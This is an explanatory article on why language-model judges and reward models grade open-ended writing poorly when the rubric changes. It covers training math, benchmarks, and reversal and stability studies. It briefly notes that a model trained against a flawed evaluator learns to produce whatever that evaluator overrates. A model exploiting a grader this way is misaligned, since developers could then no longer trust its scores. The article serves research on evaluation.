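# Why language-model judges and reward models struggle to grade open-ended writing when the rubric changes with the task

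## How language models grade writing with rubrics

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can write essays, stories and reports, and it can also grade them. Given marking instructions, it can score a text, choose between two drafts or write a critique. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading with language models as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

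Expert readers judge writing well, but they are slow and expensive. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast. They count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written in advance. But two good stories may share almost no phrases, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such formulas perform poorly on tasks like story generation. A language model can grade without a reference text, but it still needs a standard, and in open-ended writing the standard changes from one task to the next. An editor of children's fiction and a reviewer of grant proposals, for example, look for different things and forgive different faults.

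### Judges and reward models

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. The prompt contains the text to grade and any context the user adds, such as the original assignment, the marking instructions or a few marked samples. The model responds with text, from which a program extracts the score or choice. Gu and colleagues write this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text to grade, C is the context, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the evaluation. The marking instructions are just part of C, and nothing in the formula guarantees that E will depend on them.

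*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the method. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human votes on chatbot answers and found that they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The answers came from general conversations, and many of the votes came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, who chose whichever answer they personally preferred.

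A *reward model* also grades outputs, but developers train it specifically to predict which outputs people prefer. The older type, the *scalar reward model*, outputs a single number with no written reasoning. In the usual training method, described in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers collect prompts with two responses each, label the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and fit the model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the label. They generally start from an ordinary language model and, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains, replace the component that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. Some papers, including *RRC* (2026), call these models discriminative.

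A reward model is called scalar if it outputs a single number, whatever its inputs. The basic design, which is common, takes in only the prompt and the response, with no written standard. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a scalar model that also takes in a written principle and predicts whether the response satisfies it, Yes or No. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of Yes minus the logarithm of the probability of No. If the model puts 90% on Yes and 10% on No, the reward is about 2.2; with the percentages reversed, it is about −2.2.

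A *generative reward model* writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or a choice. The default prompt in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), written for a model named DeepSeek-GRM, lists general criteria and tells the model to add criteria suited to the query, weight them, analyse the responses step by step, and then score each response from 1 to 10. In use, a generative reward model looks much like an LLM judge, but it is trained differently. Many problems affect both LLM judges and reward models, so *evaluator* will refer to either.

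People use evaluators' scores to rank systems. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had two LLM judges grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions. These products search the literature and write up an answer. Both judges put Google's Gemini first, OpenAI's product second and Grok third, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one judge.

Developers also use the scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grading error does more damage here than in a ranking, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator overrates. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks whose answers no program can easily check. It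 instead used rubric-based training data and a generative reward model, with the same network writing and grading the responses. Malik and colleagues mention other uses for the scores, such as filtering training data and picking the best of several responses to show a user.

### What a rubric contains

A *rubric* is the written standard for a task. The idea comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of rubrics there as turning an implicit sense of quality into criteria that different graders can apply the same way.

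A rubric consists of *criteria*, each describing one quality for the grader to assess. Each criterion has *score levels*, the marks the grader can give. A criterion may have only two levels, met and unmet, or an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow unordered categories, which they use for response length.

A rubric can define its score levels in specific terms. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) gives evaluators a criterion for comments in peer review, the process in which scientists assess one another's papers. The criterion, actionability, measures how far a comment tells the paper's authors what to do. A level 1 comment leaves them not knowing what to do. A level 3 comment explicitly states an action but is vague about how to carry it out. A level 4 comment only implies the action but gives concrete detail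 on how to carry it out, and a level 5 comment has both the explicit action and the detail. The scale ranks concreteness above explicitness, a choice that a grader could not infer from a general sense that some comments are "more helpful" than others.

The same prompt includes *graded examples*, one for each level, with short justifications. The comment "The hGRU architecture seems pretty ad-hoc and not very well motivated" receives a 1 because it expresses doubt about a design without telling the authors what to change. Such examples show how the rubric's writer would grade cases that the level descriptions leave open.

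When a rubric has several criteria, *weights* set how much each one counts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard formula for the reward, which is the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. Rao and Callison-Burch divide that sum by the total of the positive weights, so the final score runs from 0 to 1, and they allow negative weights as penalties for specified faults.

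A grader using a *holistic* rubric gives one overall mark, while a grader using an *analytic* rubric scores each criterion separately. Chen and colleagues add an *atomic* form, which reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Separate scores let readers see which criterion a text failed and let researchers see which criteria an evaluator handles badly.

### One paragraph, three rubrics

Scientific papers usually contain a related-work section, which reviews earlier research and relates the new paper to it. A paragraph in such a section might accurately describe six earlier papers, one after another, without explaining how the new paper differs from them.

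| Rubric | Scale | Standard | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation | 0 or 1 | 1 if the cited papers support every claim made about them | 1 |
| Positioning | 0 or 1 | 1 if the paragraph states or implies what the new paper contributes or how it differs | 0 |
| Concision | 1 to 5 | 3 if every sentence is relevant but an editor could cut about a quarter without loss | 3 |

The paragraph and the concision rubric are invented, and we can suppose that an editor could cut a quarter of the paragraph. The other standards follow published ones. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) count a citation as faithful only if the source fully supports all its claims. They also require a related-work section to state the new paper's position, because the section should do more than summarize other people's research.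 Their 2026 prompts include a real example similar to the invented paragraph, which surveys ten earlier works without mentioning the new paper's contribution and is given a 0 for positioning.

All three marks are correct for the same text, and a grader who reported only that the paragraph was "fairly good" could not produce them. The combined score also depends on the rubric. The concision mark of 3 out of 5 is the midpoint of its scale, so it converts to 0.5. With weights of 3 for faithful citation, 1 for positioning and 1 for concision, the paragraph earns (3 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70. If positioning has a weight of 3 and citation a weight of 1, it earns (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.30.

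The same draft can also pass one rubric and fail another that concerns the same broad quality. Some authors state their contribution in every paragraph of the related-work section, while others state it only in the last. Şahinuç and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for each convention. One of their sample drafts states its contribution only in the final paragraph, so it scores 0 under the first rubric and 1 under the second.

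### Grading one text or comparing two

The marks in the table come from *pointwise* grading, in which the evaluator scores one text alone. In *pairwise* grading, it compares two texts and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Suppose a rival paragraph explains clearly how the new paper differs from the six earlier ones but misreports one of them. The original wins on faithful citation but loses on positioning.

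Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparisons are steadier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 10 texts make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. One remedy they propose is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

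Pairwise verdicts have a further drawback for grading against a rubric, which is that they identify the better text without establishing whether either is good enough. Two paragraphs may both fail on positioning, but the judge still has to pick one unless the format allows a tie. Şahinuç and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of reward models, because most are trained on pairs and so do not assess a text independently against explicit criteria.

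### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with human ones. For pairs of texts, the simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the text that the reference label marks as better. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50% on pairs, and less when there are more options. In most of Malik and colleagues' tests, each set of four responses contained one good one, so guessing yields only 25%.

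*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The common Spearman version uses only the rank order. If a human marks four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the evaluator marks them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the two never gave the same mark. A chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch showed a milder version of this. On the four criteria with ordered scales, an LLM judge matched the reference mark exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, while the Spearman correlations ran from 0.70 to 0.79.

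*Kappa* measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If two graders each pass 80% of texts at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The two judges that ranked the research assistants agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria, but their kappa was 0.53. For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

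### One wrong mark, several possible causes

An evaluator can fail in several ways, and all these measures can show that it has failed without showing why. Şahinuç and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that developers have tuned existing judges and reward models mainly to general benchmarks with fixed criteria and scales, and that these evaluators often fail on the varied demands of scientific writing.

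Suppose an evaluator gives the imagined paragraph a 1 for positioning. Its training may have rewarded only one standard, such as accurate and fluent prose, so it never learned to apply another. Or it may have ignored the rubric this time, in which case it would give the same score if a different rubric replaced the positioning one. Researchers use the term *rubric adherence* for the extent to which a score depends on the rubric supplied. Another possibility is that the evaluator applied the criterion, but the excellent citations raised the positioning score too, an effect called *halo* in studies of human graders.

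The rubric or the human reference mark may also be at fault. The positioning rubric accepts an implied contribution but does not specify how clear the implication must be, so a lenient reading could be defensible. The reference mark is one reader's judgment, and another competent reader might disagree with it.

These causes need different fixes. A clearer rubric won't help an evaluator that ignores rubrics, and more training on human grades won't settle a case where the humans disagree. When an evaluator does badly on an *unseen rubric*, one whose criteria or scale did not appear in its training, the right fix depends on which of these failures occurred.

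## Why learning one grading standard does not teach a model to use another

Developers usually tune an evaluator on many examples graded by a single standard, which the data often does not state. But the standard changes from one writing task to the next. An evaluator can learn to predict grades under one standard without learning how grades depend on the standard, so it may keep applying the standard it learned when a user supplies a new rubric. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about reward models in general, and Şahinuç and colleagues make it about scientific writing.

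Part of the argument is mathematical and holds for any scalar reward model that takes in only a prompt and a response. The rest is empirical and depends on what the training data contained and what the model could do before training.

### A score that cannot depend on the rubric

Most scalar reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength s, and A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). A competitor twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. A reward model's score r can be negative, so developers set the strength to e^r, which is always positive. For a prompt x and responses A and B, this gives

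P(A beats B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(x,A) leaves only the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))) = sigmoid(r(x,A) − r(x,B)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. For each training pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

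*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as a function of the prompt and the response, neither of which is a rubric. For a given prompt and two responses, the same response therefore scores higher whatever the user wanted. If one rubric favours response A and another favours response B, the model must be wrong under one of them, and a larger model or more data would not fix this.

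*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which the better of two responses changes with the criterion. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each is better under a different criterion. Without the criterion, all nine models tested chose correctly between 49% and 53% of the time, about what guessing would give.

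### How training averages hidden standards

Suppose a training set contains many comparisons between a thorough answer A and a concise answer B to the same prompt. In 70% of them, the annotators followed a standard of thoroughness and chose A. In the other 30%, they followed a standard of concision and chose B. The data record only the winners. If d is the gap r(x,A) − r(x,B), the average loss is

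L(d) = −0.7 log sigmoid(d) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−d).

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.7. That gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The fitted model predicts that A will win 70% of the time, which is correct for the annotators as a group. But a grader has to pick a winner, and this one always picks A, so it is right in every thoroughness case and wrong in every concision case. More data with the same mix would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

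The overall accuracy of 70% would not look suspicious either. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to 60–70%. A developer could not tell from the accuracy alone whether the annotators were inconsistent or were consistently following two standards.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the annotators' choices but is not an input to the model. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking does not account for how much each choice matters. In the paper's hypothetical example, a college admissions chatbot learns from users' votes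 to say less about a grant for low-income students, because the high-income majority prefers other content and outvotes the few students who badly need the information. Training can likewise give too little weight to rubrics that apply to only a small share of writing tasks.

Real datasets mix standards too. Anthropic's preference data contain one set of comparisons based on helpfulness and another based on harmlessness, and a model trained on both isn't told which standard applied to each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, so that a wide range would warn of conflicting standards. This helps, but a user still can't tell the model which standard to apply. Later work, including that of Pitis and colleagues, gave the model the standard as an input.

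### Why adding the rubric to the prompt may not be enough

When the prompt includes the rubric c, the score becomes r(x,c,y), where y is the response. The score can now depend on the rubric, but the model still has to learn how the rubric should affect it.

Suppose every training prompt contains the same instruction, to prefer the more thorough response. The model could learn a function that scores thoroughness and ignores the instruction, or one that reads the instruction and scores responses by the standard it gives. Both functions give the same scores on every training example, so they have the same loss. Their scores would differ only under a different instruction, such as "prefer the more concise response", which the training data don't contain. Which function the model learns depends on its abilities before training and on how training changes them.

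Varying the rubric during training doesn't teach a model to use it if the same response would win without it. Preference Bench is a set of 1,998 comparisons that GPT-4 generated, each with a criterion. Pitis and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, an open judge model trained on similar data. It agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it. The better response was usually obvious without the criterion, so a model could do well when training on such data while paying little attention to the criteria.

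Prometheus 2, which was trained with many written criteria, scored 80% on the reversal pairs, where only the criterion determines which response is better. Two scalar reward models trained without criteria, UltraRM and a model built on Mistral 7B, scored 88% and 87%. Training a model with many written criteria therefore does not guarantee that it will use them well.

### What the standard benchmarks contain

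Benchmarks give indirect evidence about training because developers tune and select evaluators partly by their benchmark scores. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench test reward models, as does Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on LLM judges.

| Benchmark | Source | Contents | Basis for the correct choice |
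|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs: 1,431 maths and code, 814 chat, 740 safety | Mostly checkable faults, such as a bug or a wrong fact |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 1,327 pairs: 529 maths, 441 safety, 228 code, 129 chat | Correctness or safety; in chat, a planted factual error |
| PPE | Frick and colleagues | 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers | Votes by 6,120 people with no stated standard; automatic checks |
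| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs: 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths, 42 coding | Objective correctness |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts: 495 focus, 475 factuality, 450 safety, 183 maths, 160 precise instructions, 102 with several right answers | Accuracy, safety, or following the prompt |

None of the five requires an evaluator to grade writing against a rubric made for the task. RewardBench's basic chat section tests for a "thorough and correct" response, which is a fixed standard. RewardBench also counts some older preference datasets, including 9,000 comparisons of summaries, at half weight, partly because their tasks lack clear definitions.

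RewardBench 2 includes writing requests in its focus section. The wrong responses there answer a slightly altered prompt, so an evaluator can reject them for being off topic without judging the prose. The model with the highest overall score got 98.4% of this section right.

The section on precise instructions, which adds constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", comes closest to testing a changing criterion. The same model scored only 66.3% there, and several other leading models scored below 45%. But checking for a forbidden letter is very different from judging whether a story's ending works.

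Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, describes RewardBench 2, PPE and JudgeBench as evaluation benchmarks. Some newer benchmarks do cover writing, such as WritingPreferenceBench for creative work. The benchmarks support the claim that developers have optimized evaluators mostly for correctness, safety and general preference, but they can't show that a particular model never saw a writing rubric in training.

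### Evidence of failure under a new standard

Automated essay scoring had this problem long before LLM judges existed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) reviews the history. Scoring systems learned from essays that people had marked, often all on the same question. Early systems measured features such as length, sentence complexity and vocabulary, then fitted a formula to the human marks. If longer essays happened to earn higher marks on one question, the formula could do well there and then fail on a question that rewarded a short, close argument.

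Neural networks later came closer to human markers, but large reviews still found that they generalized poorly to new questions and new groups of students. The problem was particularly serious for analytic scoring, which grades separate qualities of a text. Researchers responded by creating datasets with these separate scores and explicit rubrics, and systems such as TRATES, which uses the rubric's definitions to guide each score.

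More recently, Kucia and colleagues tested five open general-purpose language models that had not been trained to mark essays. They used three essay collections, each with its own rubric. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 under a holistic rubric but at most 0.32 and 0.41 under two analytic ones. The collections also differ in their students and assignments, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

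A second comparison used the same essays and changed only the prompt. One version included the full rubric text, while the other gave only the scale and, for the analytic rubrics, the names of the qualities. The full text raised Llama's agreement from 0.53 to 0.60 under the holistic rubric, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 and from 0.41 to 0.39 under the analytic ones. Even a model that has never specialized in one marking standard can therefore make poor use of a written rubric.

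Fine-tuned judges showed a version of the old essay-scoring problem. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) trained judges with different designs on the same data and got similar results, whether the judges generated their verdicts as text or used a separate component to output a class or number. The paper concludes that fine-tuning on a single task with a fixed prompt turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier" that overfits its training data. It points out that instruction training depends on varied data, while judges were being trained on narrow data. Developers have since tried training on varied standards, as in RewardAnything and the SciRM models of Şahinuç and colleagues.

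A newer result from Şahinuç and colleagues looks like strong evidence of the same failure. They asked models to decide whether two written assessments of a paper agreed about its novelty, a task outside SciRM's training data. Four models tuned for evaluation, other than SciRM, were right in 33% to 57% of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, was right in 71%.

But the test had only 76 pairs, and the assessments agreed in 56 of them, so a program that always answered "agree" would have scored 74%. Selene, one of the tuned models, is also a version of Llama 3.1 8B and scored 57%, against 56% for the general-purpose Llama model of that size, so there is no sign that tuning hurt it. The result is compatible with the argument but adds little support.

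### Could a general-purpose model just read the new rubric?

The main objection is that a rubric is an instruction, and developers already train general-purpose models to follow instructions of all kinds. A prompted judge may never have been trained to use one particular grading standard. If so, it might apply an unseen rubric without special preparation.

Pitis and colleagues found good evidence for this when they gave Llama 3 models the criterion for each reversal pair. The 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly 73% of the time before instruction training and 93% after. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 68% to 85%.

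The high scores of UltraRM and the Mistral reward model also count against the strongest version of the argument. Both models learned from preferences without stated criteria, but they could often use a criterion in the prompt. Perhaps they treated it as part of the user's request, since reward models are largely meant to reward responses that do what the prompt asks.

Yu and colleagues tested evaluators on 50 written principles on matters such as tone, structure and style. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of the response pairs correctly, while three scalar reward models scored between 63% and 71%. Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version of their own model without the principles, and it scored 67.4%. The scalar models therefore did about as well as an evaluator that was not given the principles.

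GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of four models whose judgments were used to create the reference labels. That can't fully explain its score, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also contributed and scored only 72.8%. The smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family scored 64.3%, so general instruction training doesn't guarantee success. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones would probably do better.

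Most of these tests use qualities that are easy to recognize, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the reversal pairs easy to judge once the criterion was known. They also ran a harder test with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, telling evaluators to go against ordinary ideas of quality and give poor responses higher ratings. UltraRM's agreement with the human votes fell only from 77% to 72%, while a complete reversal of its choices would have lowered it to about 23%. Agreement for GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model, fell from 72% to 39%, compared with 28% for a complete reversal. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction much better, but its usual preferences still affected some verdicts. Few users want to reward bad answers, but a rubric for experimental fiction might reward ambiguity that most readers would mark down.

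A judge that follows a new rubric can still choose badly if the rubric is poor. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade JudgeBench with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. With rubrics they refined using sample responses, its accuracy rose to 73.3%.

Given this objection, prompted general-purpose judges are in a better position than scalar reward models, but training on the right comparisons can narrow the gap. Pitis and colleagues trained the Mistral reward model further on about 34,000 examples, including many reversals. Its accuracy rose from 87% to 98.5% on new reversal pairs and from 68% to 79% on a separate dataset with varied instructions. Under a criterion that favored poor responses, the retrained model still agreed with 52% of the human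 votes, compared with 65% before the extra training.

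## Does the verdict change when the criteria change?

An evaluator can have high accuracy with no rubric adherence, meaning that its verdicts do not depend on the rubric. Suppose 90 of 100 test rubrics favour the text that most readers would prefer anyway. An evaluator that ignores the rubrics and always chooses the text most readers would prefer scores 90%, and its ten errors look like ordinary mistakes. An evaluator can also apply every rubric faithfully and still disagree with human graders if the rubrics contain the wrong criteria.

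A reward model with good general taste could score well on PrincipleBench without using the principle it is given, even though *RLBFF* introduced the test to check whether reward models follow such principles. The test contains 487 pairs of responses, and in each pair three annotators agreed that one response satisfied the principle and the other did not. But the principles concern faults such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing, which most readers dislike under any rubric.

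A direct test of adherence changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the criterion | The text | It changes, if the text meets only one version |
| The text, in the quality the criterion describes | The criterion | It changes, if the text now meets or fails the criterion |
| The text, in some other respect | The criterion | It stays the same |
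| Only the wording of the criterion | The text and the criterion's meaning | It stays the same |

Researchers need both tests where the verdict should change, such as reversing a criterion, and tests where it should not, such as rewording one. A judge that gives every text a failing grade would pass all the rewording tests, and a judge that answers at random would pass many of the reversal tests.

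### Reversing the response or the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of reversal on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote criteria specific to each case. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model Alibaba released in 2024. It marked each criterion as met or unmet.

Before the reversals, they trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. On criteria kept out of training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the responses. Guessing gives 0.50. Criteria that led to fails were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail". A classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics,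 a collection of criteria for answers to research questions.

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this does not show that the judge ignored the responses. Many weak responses will advise the patient to see a doctor, but few will give the correct starting dose of a second-choice drug. If clinicians had marked the same responses, a classifier could probably have predicted many of their verdicts too. Bagaria and colleagues recognize this explanation and ran the reversals to test it.

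The first reversal kept the conversation and criterion fixed. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge marked each response separately.

| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The satisfying response passes and the violating one fails | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both fail | 112 | 22.7% |
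| The satisfying response fails and the violating one passes | 88 | 17.8% |

The verdict flipped as it should have in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. A judge that passed or failed each response on a coin toss would get 25%. The satisfying responses passed 59% of the time and the violating ones 40%, so the responses did affect the verdicts, but not by much.

Mistral-7B may have caused some of these failures. If it wrote the wrong dose in a response meant to satisfy the criterion, the judge was right to fail that response. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but accept that faulty responses and ambiguous criteria may have contributed. They also list a sampling setting that lets a model's output vary between runs, so chance may have changed some verdicts.

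The second experiment kept the response fixed and used Mistral-7B to reverse the meaning of the criterion. Across 1,000 conversations, the verdict flipped for 16.8% of responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those from Meta's Llama. These figures look even worse, but almost all the unchanged verdicts were fails. For Gemma, 824 responses failed under both versions of the criterion and 8 passed under both. For Llama, 646 failed under both and 31 passed under both.

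A double fail can be correct. If one criterion requires a response to recommend ibuprofen and its reversal requires advising against it, a response that never mentions ibuprofen fails both. A double fail is certain to be an error only if the two criteria cover every possibility, as "mentions ibuprofen" and "does not mention ibuprofen" do. The published counts do not separate pairs that cover every possibility from pairs that don't, so the share of verdicts that failed to flip is an upper limit on the judge's error rate. Double passes are much more likely to be errors, since a response can rarely satisfy a criterion and its opposite, but they make up only about 1% of the Gemma cases and 3% of the Llama cases.

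The response reversals are therefore better evidence of poor adherence than the criterion reversals, but they come from one small judge. Bagaria and colleagues would need to test larger judges to establish their claim that the findings are "not a model capacity limitation".

### When two criteria favour different texts

Pairwise grading avoids the problem of a response that fails both versions, because the judge has to choose one of two texts. Pitis and colleagues built reversal pairs that work this way, but GPT-4 Turbo generated them, and the design made them easy to judge.

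*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from human judgments. It covers models that take in images as well as text, so the writing consists of image descriptions and answers to questions about images. Annotators compared two responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factual accuracy or expressiveness. For 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts, each response won on at least one criterion. For example, one description of a photograph might be more vivid while the other contains no invented details.

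The test measures how judges handle these conflicts in two ways. *Trade-off sensitivity* is the share of the 206 prompts in which the judge chose different responses for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. *Conflict matching* is the share of all 501 conflicting pairs of criteria in which the judge chose correctly on both. A judge that picks the same response whatever the criterion scores 0 on both measures, and one that chooses at random for each criterion scores about 25% on conflict matching.

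| Judge | Released | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 64.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 62.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 66.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 2025 | 16.5% | 8.4% |

Even the best judges kept the same choice under every conflicting criterion in about a third of the prompts. But a judge can have a low conflict-matching score without mostly ignoring the criteria. OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly on about 70% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get both halves of a conflict right about 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70). That is not far above its actual 43%, so most of its shortfall could come from the difficulty of judging each criterion.

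The small Qwen model, by contrast, scored only 17% on conflict matching, although its 54% accuracy on individual criteria would give about 30%. That is worse than chance and suggests that a general preference for one response, a form of halo effect, often overrode the criterion. UnifiedReward, a version of the same model tuned as a judge, scored lower still. R1-Reward, another tuned version, scored 20%, slightly better than the original, so tuning does not always reduce adherence to the criteria.

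Xiong and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by discarding every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about which response was better overall. Judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of texts.

### Stability and responsiveness

A judge may use the right criterion and still miss a change in the text that should affect the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by making small edits to individual sentences, using seven judges across four domains. The criterion was always whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence.

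Some edits widened a claim's *scope*, the range of situations it covers, by extending it to a larger population or another domain, strengthening a quantifier (such as from "some" to "all"), or turning one observation into a lasting property. Other edits increased a claim's *strength*, how firmly it is asserted, by removing a stated condition, deleting a hedge such as "may", or adding an intensifier such as "substantially". Each of these edits should change the verdict on a claim that originally matched its evidence.

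The control edits changed the formatting, register or clause order, and should not have changed the verdict. The researchers also planned to use padding and elaboration as controls, but dropped both because annotators disagreed about whether the additions changed the claim.

Three human annotators decided which edits counted by labelling 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited. The final test kept 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones. *Stability* is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same, and *responsiveness* is the share of meaningful edits after which it changed.

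| Judge | Released | Stability | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 2025 | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2025 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 2026 | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Mean | | 0.945 | 0.319 |

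On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 32% of the meaningful ones. Llama 4 Scout would have ranked near the top in a robustness test that used only harmless edits, mainly because it hardly ever changed its verdict after either kind of edit.

All seven judges responded less to strength edits than to scope edits, with means of 0.262 and 0.383. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time, the lowest rate of any edit. This matters for scientific writing, where "may reduce mortality" and "reduces mortality" need different evidence.

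The responsiveness figures depend partly on how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. Each judge gave a score, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off that kept the judge's stability at 0.90 or higher. With other cut-offs, the verdict could change after more of the meaningful edits, but also after more of the harmless ones. A judge may also have lowered its score after an edit without the score crossing the cut-off. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

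Older work had already hinted that a judge can be stable without being responsive. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that better judge models were generally more robust across different prompts but difficult to "steer" in their judgments. Developers can now automate some of these checks with a tool released in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). It generates stress tests for any combination of judge and rubric, but it varies the texts and leaves the rubric unchanged.

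### When only the wording changes

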